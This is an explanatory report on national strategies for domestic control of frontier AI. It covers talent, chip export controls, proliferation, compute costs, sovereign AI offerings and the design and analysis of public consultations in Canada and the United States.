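# Keeping frontier AI development under domestic control: talent, supply chains and proliferation in national AI strategy

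## Domestic control of frontier AI and the documents that argue for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, find a fault in a computer program and summarise a medical trial, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. The few companies that can build frontier models are nearly all in the United States and China. Other countries largely buy access to the models.

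Governments on both sides of that divide now want domestic control of frontier AI, meaning the power to decide whether an AI capability is built and used, by whom and on what terms, without another state being able to stop it. Most governments outside the United States call this AI sovereignty, but their aims differ. According to *Sovereign remedies*, a paper from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, some want to preserve a language or a culture, while others want to protect citizens' data, grow the economy or strengthen national security.

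Definitions of sovereign AI also differ. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, defines it as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A coalition under the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum emphasises a country's control over its AI systems. A ministry that downloads a foreign model and runs it on its own machines has not produced AI, but it has considerable domestic control because no foreign government can switch the model off. Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer a definition that requires countries to build their own AI. In February 2024, at the end of an Asian tour that produced agreements on national supercomputers and language models, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, popularised the phrase by declaring that every country needs sovereign AI.

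### What it takes to build a frontier model

Developers train a model by running a very large quantity of text, code and images through a program, which adjusts its internal numbers step by step until it predicts that material well. They then train it further on particular skills and on how it should behave. The final numbers are the model's weights. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

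Training and inference both need computing power, or compute. It comes from AI accelerators, specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Matt Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written for the UK government, puts the computing power behind the frontier models of 2024 at 10,000 times the 2019 level.

Clifford wanted Britain to train tens of thousands of AI professionals and, as a separate goal, to increase its share of the world's top 1,000 AI researchers. Data is the remaining input to AI development. Much of it is public text that any developer can collect, but Clifford thought that data missing from current training sets, such as scientific records in public hands, could be especially valuable.

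All this work produces the model's weights, which are easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough accelerators can run it. A country may therefore spend years gathering researchers and building data centres, then lose control of the resulting model when someone copies its weights.

### How a state loses control

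A country may lose AI researchers or fail to attract them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton did groundbreaking work on modern AI in Canada. Yet *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the federal government published in June 2026, complains of constant foreign recruitment of the country's best AI talent and of promising companies moving to the United States for customers and capital.

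Another state may cut off an input to AI development. Until January 2026, American officials reviewed applications to sell China the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip, under a "presumption of denial". *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that some lawyers call this an effective bar. Access to cloud computing is also at risk. Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms, and a foreign government could order the owners to shut them out.

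A finished model's frontier capability may also spread to states or groups that its makers or their government did not choose, which policymakers call proliferation. Spies or disloyal employees can steal the weights. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of someone else's, a method called distillation. Or the developer can publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone may download. In July 2025 Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), judged in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and usage. Neither the Chinese developers nor Beijing can recall a copy that someone has already downloaded.

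Governments can undo some of these losses more easily than others. A researcher can return, and a government can reverse a licensing decision, as happened with the H200, but nobody can take back a file once it has been copied. This may help explain why so much proliferation policy deals with chips. Customs officers can stop a chip at a border, and a thief with a frontier model's weights still needs accelerators to run the model at scale.

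### Producer states and dependent states

A producer state hosts developers of frontier models, which in practice means the United States and China. A dependent state relies on frontier models from elsewhere, as Canada, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union largely do. Both kinds of government talk about control, but they fear different things.

For a state that produces frontier AI, control means keeping the technology from leaving the country. In Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump declared it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", describes denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries as a matter of both geostrategic competition and national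 security. The plan also aims to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

For a state that depends on foreign suppliers, control means not being cut off. Canadian ministers want infrastructure that is under Canadian law and that no foreign government could restrict or withdraw at its discretion. Clifford described Britain's aim as being "an AI maker, not an AI taker", meaning that it should have its own companies at the frontier so that it would share in the profits and have some influence over the safety and values of future systems.

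American officials want allies to build on American chips, models and standards, and also to copy American export controls. The Action Plan proposes secondary tariffs, among other tools, against countries that sell rivals what the United States withholds. These aims conflict because a producer state can use its leverage over rivals against its allies too. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension between promising "dominance" and asking allies to rely on American technology. Foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud providers, he wrote, and feared that Washington would use its digital leverage as it had used its leverage in trade. He expected partnerships that leave allies some sovereignty to work better than outright dependence.

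The line between producers and dependents is not clean. Canadian ministers describe their country as home to one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world, but concede in the same strategy that its sovereign compute is "nascent". Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier developers, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the US government has power over it that the British government lacks. The labels describe a state's position on finished models, and a producer of models may still depend on others for hardware. China trains frontier models and has wanted American chips to do it. The United States imports such chips from fabrication plants in Taiwan, and its Commerce Secretary found, in an investigation that began in April 2025, that domestic semiconductor production fell short of the country's demand and defence needs.

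### Export controls and the agencies that recur

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. The main American statute for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department administers it and keeps a list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on why BIS controls the item and where the item is going. Some entries follow a list that many countries share, and others are purely American.

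BIS sets a review policy in advance for each kind of item and destination, and that policy often decides the outcome of a license application. In January 2026, without any change to the statute, BIS moved the H200 and similar chips for buyers in China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tests them first. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers read this as a relaxation that opens a path to sales, though only for exporters who meet stringent criteria.

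American controls also cover foreign-made items that contain more than a minimal share of American content. They apply inside the country too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. A company may therefore need a licence to show controlled source code to a visiting engineer in its own office, though not if the engineer is a permanent resident or a naturalised citizen. The same body of law thus applies to all three kinds of loss. It affects which researchers may work on what, it governs the sale of chips, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied it to finished models from the American developer Anthropic.

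The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reviewed the restrictions that the United States and its allies have placed on chip sales to China since 2022. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that they made limited progress in constraining Chinese AI and clearly accelerated Beijing's drive to make its own chips. A state that fears being cut off already has a reason to build its own supply, and actually being cut off makes that reason much stronger.

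The other American agency that recurs is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates policy across departments. OSTP gathers opinions and helps to write plans, but BIS issues export licences, and its decisions can stop a shipment.

### The documents and whom they bind

Governments make their case for domestic control in a recurring sequence of documents. They issue an order or announcement, call for comments, publish the responses or a summary of them, and then write a plan. Rules and laws may follow.

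| Date | State | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | United Kingdom | The government publishes Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 23 January 2025 | United States | President Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
| 6 February 2025 | United States | A request for information on the future plan appears, with a deadline of 15 March |
| 23 July 2025 | United States | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
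| 1–31 October 2025 | Canada | The government consults the public on a new AI strategy |
| 2 February 2026 | Canada | The government publishes a summary of the answers |
| June 2026 | Canada | The government publishes its strategy, "AI for All" |

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. In Order 14179, Trump gave three of his advisers 180 days to submit an action plan, and told them to find and undo anything remaining from his predecessor's AI order that stood in the way of the new policy. The order binds those officials, but under a closing clause it creates no right that a private party could enforce in court against the government.

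An office of the National Science Foundation issued the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A request for information is a US agency's public call for comments before it writes a policy, and it is not binding. The topics ranged from chips and data centres to the workforce, intellectual property and export controls. Anyone could reply once, in at most 15 pages, and the government promised only that comments would "be taken into consideration". Respondents had to let officials reuse their text without attribution, which makes it hard to trace a line in the finished plan back to the person who first proposed it.

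The government received more than 10,000 submissions and published them online. They are evidence only of what their authors wanted. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* the request, the page that hosts them, carries a disclaimer that they do not represent the government's views.

The Government of Canada also published *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, which summarizes the public's answers and 32 reports from an expert task force under eight themes, from research and talent to security. The summary is convenient, but the officials who wrote it chose the themes, and they work for the government that will write the strategy.

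The operative parts of the AI Action Plan are headed "Recommended Policy Actions" and addressed to federal agencies, although AGORA lists the plan as "enacted". One of them recommends that the Commerce Department develop new export controls on the component sub-systems of chip-making machines. Manufacturers would have to apply for licences under those controls only once BIS issued a rule. The president can also act on his own authority, as he did in December 2025 with a further order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which he presented as building on Order 14179.

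In Britain, a minister instead commissioned an independent report, Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, and laid it before Parliament. Its 50 recommendations did not commit the government to anything until it responded to them. In the UK government's response to the plan, ministers promised to expand the country's sovereign compute at least twentyfold by 2030. This is a political promise that a court would probably not enforce, though voters can punish the government for breaking it.

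Canada's strategy uses "Canada will" before nearly every action, but the actions differ in how much the government can do alone. Some are spending programmes that it can run itself. Others are bills on privacy and online safety, which need a vote in Parliament. The large data centres in the section on sovereign infrastructure depend on partnerships with private companies that officials were still finalising when the strategy appeared.

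## Choosing how much of AI to control at home

A strategy for domestic control starts with deciding which layers of AI to control: chips, data centres, models or applications. A state can control some layers and buy the rest from abroad. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls this "partial sovereignty" and argues that officials waste effort on a false choice between wholly national and wholly open systems. In CSET's account, India invests in public compute, datasets and models for Indian languages while relying on American companies for chips and much of its cloud computing.

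Other frameworks include more layers. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, lists eight: data, models, compute, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and AI safety. It defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. By that definition, a ministry that owns a data centre but employs nobody who can test the models in it has very little control.

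### Five degrees of control

At the far end, a state would control the whole chain from chip factories to applications, so no foreign government could cut it off. No country has done this. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Makers of advanced chips also depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. China is trying to build a fully domestic chain, but its chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research institute Epoch AI.

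A less ambitious government could import the chips and train frontier models itself. It could decide what the models learned, and no foreign developer could withdraw them. The chips, and their replacements every few years, would still come from abroad. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper that relies partly on a consultancy's figures, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at three to five billion dollars. They regard a cluster of that size as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026, and see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

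Running models at home costs far less. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state can build data centres to serve open-weight or licensed models to ministries and operators of critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Copies the state already holds can't be switched off from abroad, but another government can still refuse to sell it more chips, and the developer can withhold its next model.

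A state can also adapt an existing open-weight model without building much infrastructure. Its developers train the model further on official records or texts in the national language, at a cost of a few million dollars per model. This protects against neglect by global companies, which have little reason to serve a small language well. If the adapted model runs on a rented foreign cloud, though, the cloud's owner can still shut it off, and the state must then run the weights on other machines.

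The cheapest option is to buy access to foreign frontier models and negotiate the terms, such as notice before a cut-off or exemptions for allies. The state gets the best models at once but makes concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for its AI partnership with Washington. The state also has to trust the other side to maintain access. When the US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, users in allied countries lost access to them without warning.

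### What it costs to keep up

Frontier training is the option whose cost is rising fastest. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They spread the price of the chips over their working life.

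Newer figures roughly support this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. Poleg used Epoch AI's database in *The price of the frontier* and found that the cost of the most expensive training run rose roughly tenfold between 2023 and July 2026, or about a doubling each year. Poleg tracks only the most expensive run and adjusts for inflation, which may explain part of the gap.

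The assumed growth rate matters a great deal over a few years. If a competitive training run costs $1 billion in 2027, a competitive run in 2030 would cost $8 billion if the price doubled every year, $14 billion at 2.4 times a year and $43 billion at 3.5 times. Training is only part of the cost. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, against $433 million in all of 2023. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each, which together would hold fewer chips than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to Colossus 2, a single American site.

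The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, however, falls quickly. Better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost less than ten million in 2026. A determined state can build an older generation of model, but whether that is good enough depends on what the state wants it for.

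The other figure often cited in this debate is that the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. It comes from a May 2025 count by Epoch AI, which found about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. In October 2026, Epoch AI instead estimated where AI chips had gone since 2022, and put the shares at 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. Because the two counts measure different things, the lower total does not show that other countries are catching up. The two countries' share is even higher for training frontier models, at nearly all of the estimated compute in a chart by Poleg with data to August 2026.

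Counting AI compute by location also understates American control. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the machines were.

### Why governments want control anyway

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set out the producer state's case in its March 2025 reply to the White House's request for information. Lehane (2025), who signed the reply as the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. He took R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He saw the contest as one between democratic and authoritarian AI, and expected the winner's systems to spread its political principles abroad.

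Lehane concluded that the United States should win over as many other countries as possible, as well as keep its technology from China. He proposed sorting countries into groups. Those that committed to democratic principles for AI could buy American chips without a national cap. Those with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China would face tighter security conditions until they improved, and China and its close partners would get none. He added that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure, and would go to Chinese-backed projects if America moved slowly.

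OpenAI stood to gain from much of this, as it did from the copyright rules that the same submission presented as a matter of national security. The factual claim has partly held up. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the gap in model performance closed significantly over the following year, though China remains far behind in compute. The argument is weaker when it moves from American leadership to the idea that other countries are safe building on American systems, which many of them doubt.

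Canada's wish for infrastructure beyond foreign reach reflects that doubt. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned after the June 2026 order that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. In November 2025 he had already called for a European preference in public procurement, complaining that the EU was alone in having "a non-European preference de facto". Singapore, also a dependent state, has drawn a different conclusion. Its national strategy, which CSET quotes, includes the need to "connect to global networks" and pool resources with like-minded countries.

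The security argument for domestic control covers defence as well as secrecy. Attackers can use open-weight models whatever governments decide, and they can abuse closed ones through ordinary commercial accounts. A state that loses access to the best models may therefore face AI-assisted attacks with weaker tools for defence. Ministers also hope for jobs and, as Clifford did, a share of the profits. Some control also helps a state bargain with suppliers, because it can refuse bad terms if it has a working fallback.

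Language and national outlook also affect how much of AI a country wants to control at home. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, recount that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islets as disputed between Japan and South Korea. South Korea does not accept that there is a dispute, and the answer spurred Korean work on national models. The case supports the fear that foreign models will dictate what people in a country take to be true, but it also suggests that a government may want a national model partly to repeat the official position.

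### Paying twice, and buying dependence under another name

Satellite navigation illustrates the cost of duplication. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny the service in a crisis. Although GPS already worked, other powers together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems: the European Union on Galileo, China on BeiDou and Russia on restoring GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a promise of supply between allies is never fully credible, and that producer states should expect a similar rush by other states to build their own AI. Duplicating frontier AI would be worse value, because other developers overtake a model within months, while a navigation satellite serves for years.

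States can share the cost of AI infrastructure. India's new supercomputer is backed by Emirati money and uses American chips. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concluded from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they have options besides depending on Washington or Beijing.

Building AI at home can also delay its use. A hospital that waits for a national model goes without help it could already have bought. CSET argues that fast adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier. One counterargument is that many tasks do not need a frontier model. CNAS reports in *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) that the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model Switzerland trained from scratch, and that it now translates confidential documents better than Llama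 Scout, a model from the American company Meta.

A state that builds at home also gives up some of the gains from trade. Industrial electricity in Europe costs roughly twice what it does in the United States, so moving a training run there makes it more expensive. Separate national systems are also harder to connect. Defenders of trade add that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and have every reason to keep selling. That is a good argument about companies, but a government stopped the sale in June 2026.

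Much of what governments buy as "sovereign AI" may not give them control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, examines what five large American companies sell to governments. Nvidia, which reportedly earns about $30 billion a year from sovereign AI, has led or supported the building of "AI factories" in 25 countries. These are complete data centres run by a local company, often the telephone operator. The data stays in the country, but a customer switching to another maker's chips would have to rewrite a great deal of code.

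Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell "sovereign" clouds with different levels of protection. At the weakest level, the American company runs everything and adds controls, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend service in Europe, which suggests that these controls don't put customers beyond the reach of American law. A stronger arrangement has a local operator run American technology. In France, for example, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French group Thales, runs a service built on Google's cloud. This makes it harder for American authorities to demand data. Defence and intelligence agencies can buy a system that is disconnected from the company's global network, though the survey raises doubts about how complete the separation is.

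OpenAI offers governments local hosting and adapted versions of its models, but not the right to inspect or modify the underlying models. It has also shelved its data-centre project in Britain. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that products like OpenAI's often shift dependence without removing it. But they credit the companies with real benefits, including access to AI chips for local developers who had none before.

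Yew and colleagues compare these sales with twentieth-century oil concessions. American and British companies signed contracts for exclusive rights to land in the Middle East, and their control over it weakened the authority of the states that signed. The researchers fear that AI companies will get to define sovereignty by selling it as a product.

They concede that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies offer to bring one in, and a data centre can be built almost anywhere. They respond that AI companies may also extract data. Iceland, for example, provided language data in its partnership with OpenAI. AI buyers are also in a weaker position than oil states, which eventually nationalised their fields while the wells still held oil. A government that seized a data centre would get chips that lose value every year and could not count on replacing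 them.

### What other governments have chosen

A government weighing these options can start with CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), first published in April, to see what others have done. The index counts projects and adds up the money that governments have disclosed, but it does not score countries. To qualify, a project must have documented government support and an explicit national purpose. Where the budget is known, it must also have at least $2 million in public money for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. Infrastructure must be located in the country or its region.

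*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post on a co-author's blog, consensusdrift, says the first version of the dataset listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. The August update listed 184 projects in 67 countries, 40% of which had only one project. Infrastructure made up 59% of all projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money, and that Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

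Such a count does not measure how much control a country has gained. India leads with 11 projects, but a dozen small schemes may protect a country less than one good data centre. The totals combine money already spent with money that governments have only announced. CNAS also excludes purchases of ready-made AI services, so a state would not be counted for negotiating excellent guarantees of access. The lists of partners can also mislead. The entry for A.X K1, a Korean model, names only Korean partners, although its developers trained it on Nvidia chips.

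Other researchers have tried to measure control. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Mulani (2026) assesses the autonomy of 12 countries and blocs, and their ability to withstand shocks, across six parts of the supply chain. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose calculating the share of a nation's AI compute that is its own, and the same share for its frontier models. A country that used only one small domestic cluster would get a perfect score on compute, so they pair these shares with a separate measure of national power in AI.

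### A test for each layer

A more direct approach is to ask, for each layer, who could stop the supply, how fast, and what substitute would remain. Valdria, an invented country, has 12 million people, its own language, good universities, plenty of hydropower and no chip industry. Its government has $300 million to spend over four years.

| Layer | Who could stop supply | How fast | What would remain |
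|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Washington, by refusing a licence; a halt at TSMC | At the next order | Installed chips, until they fail or fall too far behind |
| Rented foreign cloud | The cloud company or its home government | Days | Domestic machines, if Valdria has bought any |
| Foreign frontier models over the internet | The developer or its government | Days | Models from another producer state; open-weight models |
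| Open-weight models on Valdrian machines | Nobody, for copies already held | Does not apply | The copies, without later versions |
| Staff who run and test the systems | Foreign employers, by hiring them | Months | New graduates, after some years |

The quickest threats are to cloud services and frontier models, so Valdria should deal with those before turning to chips. A second American supplier would help if one company failed, but not if Washington restricted them all. Valdria cannot afford to train a frontier model, since the cluster alone would cost at least ten times the budget.

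Valdria could instead spend $120 million on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of large clusters at $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, so this would buy 2,400 to 4,000 accelerators. Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, needs 64 or more in the recommended set-up, so Valdria could run at most about 40 to 60 copies. Another $100 million would pay for engineers and testing, and $20 million for four models in the national language. The remaining $60 million could replace worn-out chips.

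The government would then sort its uses of AI by how long each could be interrupted. Emergency dispatch and benefit payments would run on Valdrian machines. Officials drafting letters could use whichever foreign model was best, since they could go without it for a week.

Cyber defence fits neither group well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks. In a joint British and American test in July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Valdria's defenders would want those closed models, but the country could not secure them with any purchase it could afford, so its diplomats would have to ask for guaranteed access.

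## Running a public consultation and reading the answers

A government deciding how much of AI to control at home can consult the public before it commits money. Ministers may learn, for example, how much compute university laboratories lack or what would persuade a researcher to stay in the country. They also hope that people will accept a policy more readily after having a say in it. But people choose whether to reply to a consultation, so their answers are not a representative sample of public opinion. Officials also influence the result through the questions they ask, the time they allow for replies and the people they approach.

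### The wording of the questions

If the government of Valdria asks its citizens how many AI accelerators the state should buy, they can still answer "none", but the wording steers them towards a number above zero.

Canadian officials put 26 questions to the public in October 2025. Among other things, they asked how much "sovereign AI compute capacity" the country would need for its security and growth, and what was stopping Canadian firms from building sovereign infrastructure. They did not ask whether Canada should buy foreign services and spend the money elsewhere. The Government of Canada later reported that respondents "advocated a sovereign approach to infrastructure". Many respondents may well believe in that approach, but officials had already assumed it in some of their questions.

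In its request to the public, the US National Science Foundation stated the goal of American dominance and listed about twenty topics, but set no questions. The list did not name copyright, only "intellectual property" near the end, yet nearly all the individuals who replied wrote about copyright. An open request like this lets the public raise problems that officials did not think of, which fixed questions rarely do, but the answers are harder to compare.

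People also abandon long questionnaires. In *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026), a Canadian Press report published by meadowlakeNOW, pollster Alex Kohut pointed out that the Canadian questionnaire required people to answer some questions in their own words, so some probably gave up. The totals support him. The ministry received 64,600 answers from 11,300 respondents, an average of fewer than six each out of 26 questions. If the questionnaire followed the order in which the ministry later printed the questions, infrastructure and security, the themes closest to domestic control, came last.

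### Deadlines and invitations

The American request was open for 37 days. Canada's consultation ran for the 31 days of October, and AI minister Evan Solomon announced it only on 26 September, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The Canadian government called it a "sprint". The legal scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, objected that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and anyone with a full workload.

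OpenMedia, a digital-rights group, took part under protest, telling officials in its *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission* that the process fell far short of a serious or inclusive consultation. Others stayed away. More than 160 people and organisations signed an open letter rejecting the process, and Scassa reports that the group behind the letter planned a boycott. These critics set up their own "People's Consultation", which accepted submissions until 15 March 2026. An analyst who counts only the official answers may therefore underestimate the opposition.

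Solomon also appointed a task force and gave its members the same month to report. The 28 members, from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits, wrote 32 reports. Critics thought the task force leaned too far towards industry. It had no Black member until the government added a law student in response to a complaint from a group of Black scholars. One of the four people assigned to safety and public trust was the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian model developer with an obvious interest in how Ottawa regulates AI and spends money on it.

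Solomon's director of communications, Peter Wall, replied that the government had also held roundtables and informal discussions, and had kept in touch with civil society groups and labour representatives. He said the government wanted both the public's views and the detailed technical advice needed to make policy in a fast-moving field.

Other governments have done less. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared AI consultations that Australia, Colombia and the United States held in 2023 and 2024. It recorded how each government publicised its call, what background material it supplied, who replied, and whether officials showed that they had used the answers. The American case was the Biden administration's request for comments on open-weight models, not the one for the AI Action Plan.

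Colombia's science ministry allowed nine days for comments on its draft policy and posted the call without a link to the draft. It received replies from 73 people. Australia allowed about nine weeks, published a discussion paper, held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, and received 510 submissions. The American agency allowed 36 days and received 326 comments. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, most of which respondents skipped.

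Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments reached a broad section of its people, and stressed that fewer than 1% had responded. Canada's 11,300 respondents were a record for the ministry but only about 0.03% of the population, so 1% is a severe standard. Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of a long deadline from that of good publicity or a topical subject.

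American experience suggests that a consultation's subject affects the number of replies more than its deadline does. The request for the Action Plan was open for one day longer than the one on open-weight models and received about thirty times as many replies. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, ran another request on AI research strategy in spring 2025 and published only 333 responses. The Action Plan request probably drew so many replies because of organised anger over copyright. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments on federal AI policy, reproduces two letters that match almost word for word, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from a small-business owner. Both protest against OpenAI's and Google's requests for special treatment under copyright law.

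### Who replied in Canada

Of the respondents to Canada's consultation, 83% were individuals and 17% replied for an organisation. The Government of Canada also lists respondents' sectors on its website, and the largest was IT, technology and cybersecurity at 35%. But only 1,860 people named a sector, so that 35% is 645 people, less than 6% of all respondents. Of the 3,132 who gave a location, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population and is home to Mila, one of the country's three national AI institutes.

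A poll gives a better idea of what the public at large thinks, because it does not depend on people caring enough about AI to seek out a government form. In early November 2025 Kohut's firm asked 1,687 Canadians what attitude the government should take to AI. Sixty percent wanted it to be sceptical and protect people from harm and deception, while 40% wanted it to support AI and make sure the economy benefited. The firm polled online without a random sample, so it could not calculate a margin of error.

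### Counting the American answers

NITRD published the 10,068 replies that it judged responsive to the request, so the total was already filtered. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sorted them further in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). IFP attributed 9,313 submissions, about 93%, to individuals. About 40% of those were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, although the government had required a name. More than 90% were extremely short and negative in tone, and IFP judged them to contain nothing of substance. About 95% concerned AI and copyright.

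IFP then picked out 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain policy ideas. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them and tagged each with one or more of 20 topics. It published counts for eight topics that overlap with its own interests.

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of the 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
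| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open source | 156 | 3% |

The number of recommendations on security equals the number of organisations only by coincidence. The shares cannot be added together because one recommendation may carry several tags. A call to fund the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives academics and start-ups access to compute, could count as both infrastructure and basic science. The labels are also broad. The talent and education figure covers school lessons and retraining for displaced workers as well as immigration rules for researchers.

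The results are very different if we count submissions instead of recommendations. If 95% of the 9,313 individuals wrote about copyright, they account for about 8,850 submissions, or 88% of the total. The remaining submissions number about 1,220, or 12%. No subject in the table could therefore have appeared in more than 12% of submissions, unless the copyright letters also discussed data centres or chips, which is unlikely given their length. Export controls and open source would barely appear in the count.

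Counting submissions gives most weight to whichever group can persuade the most people to write, while counting recommendations favours organisations with the staff to make many of them. The 721 organisations made between six and seven recommendations each on average, so one that made twenty had about three times the weight of an average one in that count. The results also depend on which kinds of organisation respond. According to IFP, think tanks concentrated on security and export controls, while frontier developers wrote about infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad, and avoided civil rights and evidence of risks.

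Neither count measures how many Americans hold a view, how strongly they hold it or how good their reasons are. The topic counts also don't show which side people took. Most recommendations on export controls were for making them stronger or more effective, but many were for easing the burden on American companies, and both kinds went under the same heading. Dropping the short letters also loses information, because thousands of two-line complaints from illustrators are evidence of who expects to lose from a policy, even if each one is a poor policy proposal.

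The number of organisations depends on how the submissions are sorted. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, counted 755 submissions from companies, non-profit groups, state and local governments, professional associations and academics. That equals the total of 10,068 minus the 9,313 that IFP counted as individuals. The gap between 755 and 721 may therefore come from 34 submissions that IFP set aside as unlikely to contain policy ideas. Whoever sorts the submissions also has to decide whether a professor writing on university letterhead counts as an individual or an institution.

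In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used their own reading and language-processing software to match the positions in the submissions to a set of worldviews about AI. They found that companies broadly supported American leadership and light regulation, though with many differences between them, while civil society groups stressed risk and accountability. Sorting by worldview reveals differences within an industry that topic tags can conceal.

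### Letting AI models sort the answers

Canada's innovation ministry received 64,600 written answers and nearly 300 papers and letters. Its staff used SimpleSurvey, a survey program that picks out keywords, topics and tone. They also built a "classification pipeline" in which language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and sub-themes. People reviewed the results at several stages, and the ministry reported that it had put at least 90% of answers in the right category.

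The Government of Canada called the result thorough and unbiased, and said the method had saved months. Officials also consulted outside research experts, who suggested a way to search for minority opinions. Parts of the published summary come directly from the models' output.

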